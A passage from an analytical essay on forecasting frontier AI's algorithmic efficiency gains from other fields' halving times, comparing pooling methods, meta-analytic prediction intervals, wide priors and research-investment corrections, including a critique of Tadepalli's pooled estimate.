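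The logarithmic pool makes more sense when the sources are well-calibrated experts with different evidence about the same event. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who puts the probability of an outcome at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50%. The linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. A well-calibrated expert would say 0.1% only with strong evidence, while 50% reflects no evidence either way, so the combined probability should be low.

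The linear pool is better when the forecaster doesn't know which source to trust. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 3.2%. But if each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the probability is the simple average, 5.5%. Conflicting analogues are closer to this case. The solver record is not evidence against a 9-month halving time in image recognition, so multiplying the two distributions treats them as evidence about a shared quantity that may not exist.

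A linear pool of different, well-calibrated forecasts is always too wide, a fault that *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) analyses in general terms. The paper looks at where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these positions spread evenly over the scale, with a variance of 1/12. In a linear pool, an outcome's position is the weighted average of its positions in the separate forecasts. This average varies less than the separate positions because they don't move exactly together, so the outcomes bunch towards the middle of the pooled distribution.

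This width is useful when the separate forecasts are too narrow, which Gneiting and Ranjan say is common in practice. The problem is serious for forecasts based on analogue domains. The published interval of 4 to 25 months for image recognition covers errors in measuring image recognition but not the chance that frontier AI progresses at a different pace, so it is much too narrow as a forecast for frontier AI.

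The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a linear pool of overconfident experts may remain overconfident if their views are similar. For example, pooling the estimates for image recognition (9 months) and language models (8 months) barely widens the forecast range, although both could be poor guides to the next five years.

Some forecasters average quantiles instead, averaging the fields' 10th percentiles, then their medians, and so on. According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, this gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a smaller variance. With normal distributions, the standard deviation of the result is the weighted average of the separate standard deviations. In the example it is 0.3 again, so the disagreement between the fields adds nothing to the spread. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*,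 tested the method on 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also produces a weighted average of distributions, but it sets the weights according to how well each model explains some data D. The prediction for a new quantity y is:

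p(y | D) = Σ p(y | h) p(h | D), where p(h | D) ∝ p(h) p(D | h)

Here h is one of the models, p(h) is its probability before we see the data, and p(D | h) is the probability of the data D under that model.

The formula needs a single dataset to which all the models apply. The analogue domains don't provide one, because each field's halving time describes only that field's history.

A forecaster can make the hypotheses mutually exclusive by restating them as claims about frontier AI, such as "frontier AI progresses at the image recognition rate" and "frontier AI progresses at the solver rate". The forecaster could then test them against measurements of frontier AI. Before any such measurements, p(h | D) equals p(h), and the method is just a linear pool with the forecaster's own weights. The problem arises once there are measurements, because the formula assumes that exactly one hypothesis is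 true.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection" and illustrates the problem with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a model that predicts membership for the points inside it. A majority vote of the three is therefore always right. Bayesian model averaging moves its weight to the circle with the lowest error rate, so its accuracy falls as data accumulate, even if two models have error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

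The weights can quickly become extreme. In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues calculate that on 100 examples, a model with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%. In the tests that favoured combining models, they tried 59,049 sets of voting weights for ten decision trees on each of 50 datasets. The combinations averaged 83.9% accuracy, against 81.6% for ordinary Bayesian model averaging and 82.4% for a single tree.

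The same thing would happen with rates of progress. Suppose frontier AI's true rate is 0.60 log points a year, slightly closer to the image recognition rate of 0.92 than to the solver rate of 0.21. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.3, ten independent measurements would typically favour image recognition by about 15 to 1, and twenty by more than 200 to 1. The forecaster would become almost certain of a rate about 50% higher than the true one. Combining the models would instead put about 55% of the weight on image recognition and 45% on solvers, which gives the correct 0.60.

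Like similarity weighting, though, this method can't produce a rate outside the range of the fields.

### Multi-level models

A multi-level model treats frontier AI as one more field with a rate of its own. Statisticians developed this approach for meta-analysis, the combination of results from separate studies, where they call it a random-effects model. It has two levels:

measured ln g(i) = true ln g(i) + measurement error, with variance s(i)²

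true ln g(i) = μ + field's own deviation, with variance τ²

The common mean μ is the centre of the distribution of true rates across fields, and the between-domain variance τ² describes how much those rates differ from field to field. More precise measurements reduce s² but leave τ² unchanged.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to the mean effect, μ. They compare eight real medical trials that agree closely with 80 invented studies whose results vary widely. Both sets give the same mean. They also give the same standard error, because the larger number of invented studies offsets their disagreement. A doctor who saw only the mean wouldn't know that the treatment worked reliably in the real trials but unpredictably in the invented ones.

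To predict the result in a new study, they propose this interval:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

The hats mark estimates, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. In their example, 14 studies compared how easily people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the mean difference was 0.19 to 0.53, but the interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74.

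We use halving times, in months, from six fields: algorithms in general (34), integer programming since 2001 (40), chess (36, the middle of its range), image recognition (9), language models (8) and translation (5). We assume each measurement has a log standard deviation of 0.4, which is roughly what the published intervals for image recognition and language models imply. The calculation has four steps.

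1. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a halving time of 16 months.
2. The variance of the six logarithms is 0.85. Subtracting the measurement variance of 0.16 leaves τ̂² = 0.69.
3. The squared standard error of the mean is 0.85 / 6 = 0.14.
4. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78 for a 95% interval, so the interval extends 2.78 × √(0.69 + 0.14) ≈ 2.5 either side of the mean logarithm, a factor of about 12.

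The 95% interval for a new field runs from 1.3 months to 17 years, and the 80% interval runs from 4 to 65 months. The 95% interval for the common mean alone is 6 to 46 months, but using it for frontier AI would mean assuming that frontier AI is an average field.

Part of this width comes from the small number of fields. With only the four fields from the earlier similarity example, t rises to 4.3 and the interval widens to between about nine days and 31 years, even though those four fields differ less than the six do.

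### Estimating the between-domain variance from a few fields

Six fields are too few to estimate τ precisely. Under the same assumptions, a 95% interval for it runs from about 0.4 to 2.2. At the lower end, nearly all fields would have halving times within a factor of about 2 of the typical one, and at the upper end, within a factor of nearly 80. Even with 14 studies, a Bayesian version of the analysis by Higgins and colleagues gave a 95% interval for τ² from 0.000024 to 0.196.

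The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty only roughly, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls its use here an ad hoc modification. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested such intervals on simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. In a case with seven studies that differed substantially, the standard 95% intervals covered only 80–90% of the true effects on average. Half of the intervals covered at least 98%, but a minority were far too narrow and pulled the average down.

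A more elaborate method, which simulates the possible errors in τ², kept its average coverage close to 95% with as few as three studies, but the coverage of individual intervals varied widely. With five studies, 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20–60%. A forecaster has only one set of analogue domains and can't tell what share of the true effects the resulting interval covers.

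The intervals that are too narrow often occur when the estimate of τ² is zero, which happens when the results differ by no more than measurement error would explain. The six fields fall into two groups, neural networks with halving times of 5, 8 and 9 months and the rest with 34, 36 and 40 months. Within each group, the halving times differ by less than the assumed measurement error, so τ̂² is zero. A forecaster who ignored τ² would then predict a halving time of roughly 4.5 to 11 months for a new neural network field, whereas the interval reached 17 years with all six fields in one group.

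The narrower interval depends on some favourable choices. Translation and language models both use the Transformer, the chess figure is the middle of a wide range, and the list leaves out the earlier integer programming record, which at 13 months would fall between the two groups.

Higgins and colleagues call the underlying condition exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher figure from one study than from another. If some feature is likely to matter, the analyst should include it in the model, and the condition then applies only to the differences that feature doesn't explain. A forecaster who believes that neural networks improve faster shouldn't treat all six fields as exchangeable. But separating the neural network fields from the others leaves only three in each group, which gives little information about how much neural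 network fields differ from each other.

τ² also mixes real differences in pace with differences in how researchers measured it. Higgins and colleagues separate the two in principle, by writing each study's effect as a true effect plus a bias, but say that they are hard to separate in practice. If timing solvers and fitting curves to published results tend to give different answers, some of the 0.69 reflects the methods. The true rates would then vary less than the calculation suggests, and the prediction interval would be too wide.

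The model can also improve the estimate for a field already in the list. It moves each measurement a fraction s² / (s² + τ²) of the way towards the common mean. In this example the fraction is 19%, which raises the halving time for language models from 8 months to about 9. The other fields therefore have little influence on the forecast if frontier AI continues the language model record. If frontier AI is a new field, they matter much more but leave the forecast very uncertain.

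### Tadepalli's pooled estimate

Tadepalli pools four estimates of the yearly rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task, which is an input to his recent model of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Log standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a language model, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train a language model | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1/6 |
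| Part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1/6 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight because it concerns the compute needed to run an AI model, which in his model determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. He doesn't rely on it alone because it comes from a small group of openly available models over a short period and infers compute from prices. The other three estimates cover about a decade and measure compute directly, but they concern training.

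The weighted average of the rates is 0.92 a year, a halving time of 9 months. Tadepalli makes this the median of a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. He sets the standard deviation of that logarithm to 0.40, the weighted average of the four standard deviations in the table. The resulting 95% interval is 0.42 to 2.02.

The pooled distribution has the spread that averaging quantiles on a logarithmic scale would give, so it isn't a linear pool in the usual sense, although he calls it one. The spread reflects the errors within each source but not the disagreement between them. The distribution would be the same if all four sources had reported exactly 0.92 with the same errors, even though the highest rate is 13 times the lowest.

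We can repeat the calculation with a true linear pool, which is a mixture of four log-normal distributions with the same weights, and with a logarithmic pool.

| | Tadepalli's distribution | Linear pool (mixture) | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rate | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 95% interval | 0.42–2.02 | 0.07–2.5 | 0.26–1.13 |
| Chance of a rate above 0.86 | 57% | 58% | 11% |
| Chance of a rate below 0.42 | 3% | 18% | 25% |
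| Chance of a rate below 0.20 | under 0.01% | 17% | 0.4% |

The mixture and Tadepalli's distribution have almost the same centre, with a mean rate of about 1.0 in both, and almost the same chance of exceeding 0.86. That threshold is his central estimate of the yearly growth in research staff, and in his model progress can sustain its own acceleration only if efficiency grows faster than research input. His simplification therefore barely affects the estimated chance of this happening. (His simulations put the chance at 56% because they also vary the growth in staff.)

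The low tail changes much more. The chance of a rate below 0.42 (a halving time longer than about 20 months) rises from 3% to 18%. The chance of a rate between 0.42 and 0.86 falls from 41% to 24%, so the total below the 0.86 threshold stays about the same. The probability that the compute needed for a fixed result will fall at least eightfold in five years is about 97% under Tadepalli's distribution and 82% under the mixture.

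Nearly all of the mixture's extra probability at low rates comes from the 0.09 estimate. The mixture puts about a sixth of its probability near that figure and almost none between 0.20 and 0.42, but anyone who takes 0.09 seriously has no good reason to rule out 0.3. The mixture has this gap because it assumes that one of the listed sources is right, and a multi-level model would fill the gap.

Tadepalli considered a logarithmic pool and rejected it because it also weights sources by their precision. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives no interval for the 0.09 figure, so he borrowed the standard deviation from the language model training estimate. With that value, the pool has a median of 0.54. Doubling the standard deviation for the 0.09 figure alone raises the median to 0.86, so the forecast would depend largely on an assumed standard deviation.

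The 0.09 figure also measures something different from the other three. It leaves out improvements that grow with scale, while the language model training estimate of 0.99 covers both kinds of progress over the same years, so averaging the two combines a part with a whole. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives a figure for total progress, which is 2.1× a year in its current version, or a rate of 0.74. Using that instead of 0.09 would raise Tadepalli's average from 0.92 to 1.03, and leaving the source out would raise it to 1.08.

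There is still a case for including the smaller figure, because Tadepalli's model holds computing hardware fixed, and improvements that depend on ever larger training runs might then stop. If they did, 0.09 could be closer to the right rate than 0.99. But the weight on 0.09 should then be the probability that these improvements will stop, which is a forecast about computing, not a judgment of a study's quality. In the mixture, the chance of a rate above 0.86 is 70% if that probability is zero, 58% if it is one sixth, and 35% if it is one half.

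## Using the spread as a wide prior

Tadepalli's average leaves out most of the disagreement between his sources. A more cautious approach keeps that disagreement by using a wide prior instead of a single figure. Measured halving times range from about 8 months for language models to 72 months for linear programming. On this view, a forecaster can't derive the halving time for frontier AI from these measurements, but can use them to decide which values to take seriously. The forecaster then relies on direct measurements of language models to narrow the prior.

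### Building the prior

In a simple version, the halving time H has a log-normal distribution with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 1.0. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Since e^1.645 ≈ 5.2, the 90% interval for H runs from 12 / 5.2 ≈ 2.3 months to 12 × 5.2 ≈ 62 months. The rate of progress is 8.32 / H, so it also has a log-normal distribution, with a median of 0.69 a year and the same log standard deviation.

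The median and standard deviation are both judgments. The median is a little below the 16-month average of the six fields in the multi-level model, because frontier AI has more in common with the faster neural network fields. The standard deviation is slightly above 0.91, the same model's value for a new field after combining the between-domain variance with the error in the mean.

Data on other technologies support a spread of about this size. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated improvement rates for 1,757 areas of technology covering 97% of US patents. Only about 30 areas had long performance records. Among those, areas whose patents were more central in the patent citation network had improved faster, and Singh and colleagues used that relationship to estimate the rest. A log-normal curve fitted the estimates best,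 with a log standard deviation of 0.94 after a small shift. The true spread is probably wider, because regression estimates vary less than the quantities they estimate. Patent centrality correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, which suggests a true figure nearer 0.94 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2.

The typical technology in that study doubled in performance about every 70 months, much longer than the prior's median halving time. Computing and communications come closer. Of the 174 areas in that category, 106 (61%) had estimated doubling times under 23 months, while the prior gives a 74% chance that the halving time for frontier AI is under 23 months. The comparison is loose because Singh and colleagues estimated gains in performance, not savings in compute.

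### Log-normal or log-uniform

A log-uniform prior on the same range, 2.3 to 62 months, gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a halving time between 4 and 8 months is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The median is still 12 months and the log standard deviation is 0.95, so the two priors have similar summary statistics, but they differ in the middle and at the edges.

| Halving time | Log-normal prior | Log-uniform prior |
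|---|---|---|
| Under 2.3 months | 5% | 0% |
| 2.3 to 6 months | 19% | 29% |
| 6 to 24 months | 51% | 42% |
| 24 to 62 months | 19% | 29% |
| Over 62 months | 5% | 0% |

The log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who knows the limits but has no idea where the answer lies between them, while the log-normal suits one who thinks moderate rates are more likely than extreme ones but can't name a firm limit. Firm limits are hard to defend here. A range of 2.3 to 62 months assigns zero probability to both the 72-month halving time for linear programming and MIRI's estimate of about two months for models catching up with existing capabilities, and later evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

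A flat prior over the range is not neutral, because its median depends on how progress is measured. A flat distribution over halving times has a median of 32 months, while a flat distribution over the corresponding rates has a median equivalent to a halving time of 4.5 months. A distribution that is flat over the logarithm of either quantity gives the same median, but it is also an assumption.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

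Davidson (2021) worked through a similar problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He wanted a starting probability for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become. The forecaster in his report knows only how much effort has gone into AI research since 1956 and that this effort had not produced AGI by the end of 2020.

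Davidson's model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A standard approach, which goes back to Laplace, initially treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson concluded that forecasters should distrust priors whose main merit is simplicity and should base their priors on reference classes where possible, preferably several. He used four to estimate the chance of success in the first year.

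| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 or 1/50 on cautious or optimistic assumptions | Most informative |
| Technologies with a large impact that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
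| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Davidson thought a precise formula for combining the classes was unhelpful and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He thought other people could reasonably choose figures at least three times higher or lower.

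If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1/100 and a century of research then fails. The estimate falls only to 1/110 with v = 10, but to 1/200 with v = 1 and to 1/1100 with v = 0.1. Davidson argues that v should be low when several reference classes seem relevant, the classes differ, and the cases within each class vary. Disagreement between classes therefore widens the prior and makes it respond more to evidence. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

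With N = 300 and v = 1, and after 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%. Davidson also tried counting trials by researchers' working years and by growth in computing, and both gave higher figures. He then put a prior over the models, with 30% on each way of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of models that had given AGI a high probability before 2020. The combined estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

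This reweighting can matter more than the initial weights. With equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 9.5% if the weights stayed fixed. Updating on 64 years without AGI reduces the weight on 1/10 from 33% to about 7%, and lowers the probability to 5.4%.

One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the approach "useless" because research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could help us estimate that of later ones. Davidson responds to this kind of criticism that his choice of inputs matters much more than modeling research as repeated trials. A prior on the halving time needs no trials, so it avoids this problem, but it depends just as much on the choice of reference classes.

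### Fast rates dominate expected gains

The width of a prior affects the expected gain as well as the uncertainty. Suppose the halving time for frontier AI is equally likely to be 8 or 36 months. Over five years, efficiency improves 181-fold in the fast case and 3.2-fold in the slow one. The expected gain is the average, about 92-fold, which is what a steady halving time of 9.2 months would produce. Over one year, the expected gain is about 2-fold, equivalent to a steady halving time of 11.6 months.

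| Horizon | Expected gain in efficiency | Steady halving time with the same gain | Steady halving time with the same expected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0× | 11.6 months | 15.0 months |
| 5 years | 92× | 9.2 months | 22.7 months |
| 10 years | about 16,000× | 8.6 months | 27.7 months |
| 20 years | about 540 million× | 8.3 months | 31.3 months |

The equivalent halving time shortens because the fast case accounts for a growing share of the expected gain, 69% after one year and 98% after five. Giving the fast case a lower probability only delays this shortening. If its probability is 10% instead of 50%, the expected ten-year gain is still about 3,300-fold, equivalent to a steady halving time of 10.3 months.

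The slow case dominates the last column of the table, which averages the compute that a fixed result will still require. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the corresponding result for discount rates, which economists use to convert future money into present value. At a discount rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, which has the same form as the compute still required, e^(−gt). Weitzman argued that when r is uncertain, an economist should average the values of e^(−rt) rather than the rates. The high-rate scenarios soon contribute almost nothing to that average, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

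Weitzman also showed that the equivalent rate at each moment falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, weighted by how much each scenario still contributes. Efficiency gains grow as e^(gt), so the same calculation shows their equivalent rate rising at that speed. A wider prior therefore puts the expected gain further above the gain at the average rate.

Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, derived a discount rate for investments that grows with the time horizon, and showed that expected future value and expected present value can support opposite decisions. In his example, half the experts expect the capital market to return 5% a year and half expect it to return nothing, while a project offers a certain 1%. After 200 years, a dollar in the project becomes about $7.30, and a dollar in the market becomes either $1 or about $17,000. The market therefore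 has the higher expected future value, at more than $8,000. But discounted at the market return, the project's $7.30 is worth $7.30 today if that return is zero and a small fraction of a cent if it is 5%. The project's expected present value is about $3.70, well above its cost of $1, so it is worth funding by Weitzman's method.

Gollier thought both criteria were arbitrary because neither started from people's preferences or from who would bear the risk. He later reconciled them by adding risk aversion, in *Expected net present value, expected net future value, and the Ramsey rule* (2010). In *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (2010), Freeman sided with Weitzman, proving that choosing by expected future value can lead a planner to reject projects that would make people better off on average.

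For algorithmic progress, the choice again depends on whether a decision turns on expected efficiency or on expected compute.

### An infinite expected gain

With the log-normal prior, the expected gain in efficiency is infinite over any period, even a week, because the gain grows exponentially with the rate, while the probability of very high rates falls more slowly than any exponential. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a similar problem in climate economics, where a tiny probability of discount rates near zero makes the expected harm from warming approach infinity.

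Ruling out the fastest halving times makes the average finite, but its value then depends almost entirely on the cut-off.

| Shortest halving time allowed | Median five-year gain | Expected five-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19× | about 1,000× |
| 2 months | 27× | about 5 million× |
| 1 month | 31× | more than 500 trillion× |
| No limit | 32× | infinite |

The log-uniform prior is bounded, but its expected five-year gain is still about a million-fold, and nearly all of that gain comes from halving times close to 2.3 months. A forecaster who uses a bounded prior therefore needs a reason for the bound, such as a limit on how fast researchers can run experiments.

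Percentiles avoid the problem because a shorter halving time always means a larger gain. Each percentile of the halving time therefore converts directly into a percentile of the gain, and the far tail doesn't affect the other percentiles.

| Horizon | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1× | 1.4× | 2× | 3.9× | 36× |
| 5 years | 2× | 6× | 32× | 900× | about 60 million× |

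### Fields measured because they improved

The main objection to this method is that the analogue domains are a convenience sample rather than a random draw from all fields, so the share of them that improved at a given pace is not the probability that frontier AI will do the same. Worse, researchers often measured a field because it had improved. Grace says that integer programming, the fastest field in her survey, attracted attention after the fact because of its gains, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the warning. Grace suspects the same of her physics simulations, which came from a report that argued for funding such work, and of a production-planning problem that became about twice as fast to solve every year from 1988 to 2003.

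Within SAT solving, Grace found significantly faster progress in surveys that chose their problems in hindsight than in contests. She therefore trusts contests and other tests planned in advance more than retrospective studies.

A biased sample can make algorithms seem to improve faster than they usually do. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson point out that the evidence came only from linear solvers. In their survey, which did not select for speed, 30% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware for inputs of a million items, and 43% did for a billion. Nearly half the families barely improved, whereas the log-normal prior gives only a 5% chance that the halving time exceeds 62 months. If frontier AI were a random draw from the algorithm families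 in textbooks, the prior would be far too optimistic.

People want to forecast frontier AI partly because it has improved so quickly, so other fields that attracted attention for the same reason may be fair comparisons, but only if the forecaster includes what happened after people noticed them. Linear and integer programming both slowed sharply after their early gains. Forecasts based on records that end during a field's best years will overestimate progress over the next few years.

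Grace answers the objection by saying that an optimistic sample still gives a good picture of how fast progress can be, provided the forecaster reads it that way. Correcting for slow, unmeasured fields supports this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that frontier AI will progress like those fields, with a median halving time of 48 months and the same log standard deviation of 1.0. The fast end of the 90% interval then barely changes, from 2.3 to 2.7 months, but the slow end goes from 62 months to more than 11 years. The median halving time lengthens from 12 to 17.5 months, which reduces the median five-year gain from 32-fold to 11-fold.

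Davidson made a similar correction. The eleven successful research efforts on his list took a median of 75 years to complete, but the list left out failures. His optimistic reading gave AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of the start of research. To account for the missing failures, he also made a conservative estimate of 25% within 100 years, which lowered the first-year chance from 1/50 to 1/300.

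The size of such a correction is a guess, since nobody has measured the missing fields. Davidson describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and a prior on halving times can be defended in the same way, as a belief that the historical records inform but don't determine. Forecasters can check the prior by asking whether they would accept the bets it implies, such as odds of 19 to 1 against a halving time below 2.3 months. But if they defend it this way, they can't claim that the 90% interval would contain the truth in 90% of similar cases.

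### Whether so wide a prior can guide a decision

Critics can also complain that the prior is too wide to be useful. Its 90% interval for the five-year gain runs from 2-fold to 60 million-fold, which seems to exclude almost nothing.

Many decisions, however, depend on a threshold rather than the whole interval. Suppose a government regulates training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to know whether, in five years, developers will be able to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with a tenth of the compute. The prior gives a 66% chance that they will, or 51% with the correction for unmeasured fields. It also gives a 95% chance of at least a 2-fold gain and a 24% chance of at least a 1,000-fold gain. A government that planned to leave the limit unchanged for five years would have good reason to reconsider, even without knowing the halving time.

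Using a spread of rates this way has precedents. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) estimates how forecast errors grow with time across many technologies, and uses the results to give a range for future solar panel prices and the chance that one technology will overtake another. Governments have also acted on uncertainty about rates. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, Britain and France replaced a constant discount rate with one that declines over time, a policy whose theoretical basis is Weitzman's result.

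The complaint is stronger when the threshold falls near the middle of the distribution. Tadepalli's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration corresponds to a halving time of 9.7 months. The chance of a shorter halving time is 41% under the wide prior and 57% under his narrower distribution. Neither figure would settle whether to prepare for such an acceleration, and adding more solvers or chess programs as analogues is unlikely to change that.

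## Research investment and the claim that frontier AI has no precedent

A halving time shows how quickly a field improved but not how much research the improvement took. None of the methods described so far corrects for the amount of research, which gives critics their best reason to reject the analogues altogether. They can argue that no earlier field expanded its research staff and computing budget as fast as frontier AI has, so no halving time from another field applies to it.

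### Why raw halving times may not transfer

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 log points) since late 2022, and its compute spending 3.7-fold a year (1.3 log points). Tadepalli cites similar headcount growth across AI laboratories more broadly, at roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT.

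Older fields of software grew much more slowly. According to Forethought, between 1970 and 2014 programming jobs in the United States increased about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. These increases average around 7% a year. At OpenAI's rate, a 12-fold increase would take less than three years.

If more research produces more progress, the 34-month halving time for textbook algorithms, which a slowly growing profession achieved, may be a poor guide to progress at a laboratory that doubles its staff every ten months. Weighting or pooling the fields can't fix this, because most of them would underestimate progress, and a wide prior built from the same records would be centred on too slow a rate. Hanson's suspicion of people who claim their case is an exception also applies less here, because anyone can measure the difference in growth.

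A forecaster who accepts all this can still learn from other fields by measuring how much each one improved for a given increase in research, rather than per year. The forecaster can then apply that ratio to the research now going into AI.

### The Jones model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways to measure this ratio. They use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy:

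(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of a technology, I is the research input at a given time, and θ is a constant. The left side is the rate of progress, g. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

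Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of g itself:

growth rate of g = λ × g(I) − β × g

Here g(I) is the yearly growth rate of research input. If progress is steady, g doesn't change, so the left side is zero and

g = (λ/β) × g(I) = r × g(I)

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The halving time in months is 12 ln 2 / (r × g(I)).

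This result holds only if research input and efficiency have both grown at constant rates for some time. Otherwise it can mislead, as it does for the chess program Stockfish. From 2013 to 2024, the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes grew by 23% a year, while the program's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives r = 2.4, but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the full model to daily test counts and 255 measurements of efficiency, they got r = 0.83. Testing had not grown steadily, and much of the efficiency gain came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

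### Estimates of r

For most fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured research input by counting the authors who published on each subject, and started from a broad prior for r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models, but counted papers instead of authors. Forethought calculated the figure for algorithms in general by dividing Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by the 7% growth in programmers and degrees.

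The last column of the table is based on research input growing by 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's central estimate of staff growth at frontier laboratories. Each starred growth rate is the field's rate of progress divided by r, using the r that Erdil and colleagues got from simple division or, for language models, the r in the table.

| Field | Research input counted | Growth of input per year | r | Interval for r | Raw halving time | Corrected halving time |
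|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of changes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 (95%) | 19 months | 12 months |
| Linear programming | Authors | 0.07* | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 (90%) | 76 months | 9 months |
| Image recognition | Authors | 0.64* | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) | 9 months | 6.7 months |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 0.46* | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 (90%) | 11 months | 6.1 months |
| Language models | Papers | about 0.6* | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 (90%) | 8 months | 5.1 months |
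| SAT solvers | Authors | 0.08* | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 (90%) | 24 months | 2.7 months |
| Algorithms in general | US programmers and degrees | 0.07 | about 4 | None | 34 months | 2.4 months |

The record for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, measures savings in training experience instead of compute. Ho and Whitfill's own estimate of r for image recognition is slightly lower, at 1.3 with a 90% interval of 0.7 to 2.1.

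The growth column supports part of the critics' argument. Image recognition and language models had some of the fastest growth in research and the fastest progress, while research on solvers grew by only 7% or 8% a year and progress was much slower. But it also weakens the claim that frontier AI has no precedent, because the number of authors working on image recognition with deep learning grew about three quarters as fast as OpenAI's staff.

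Correcting for investment makes the fields agree more closely. The raw halving times range from 8 to 76 months and the corrected ones from 2.4 to 12, and the variance of their logarithms falls by about half. Some of this agreement is artificial, because the shared prior pulls the estimates for fields with little data towards r = 1. For linear programming, the estimate with the prior is r = 1.1, while simple division gives 1.5.

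The correction also makes the predicted progress much faster. The geometric mean of the halving times is 19 months before the correction and 5.5 months after it. Over five years, the compute needed for a fixed result would fall 9-fold without the correction and 2,000-fold with it.

### A correction that reverses the ranking

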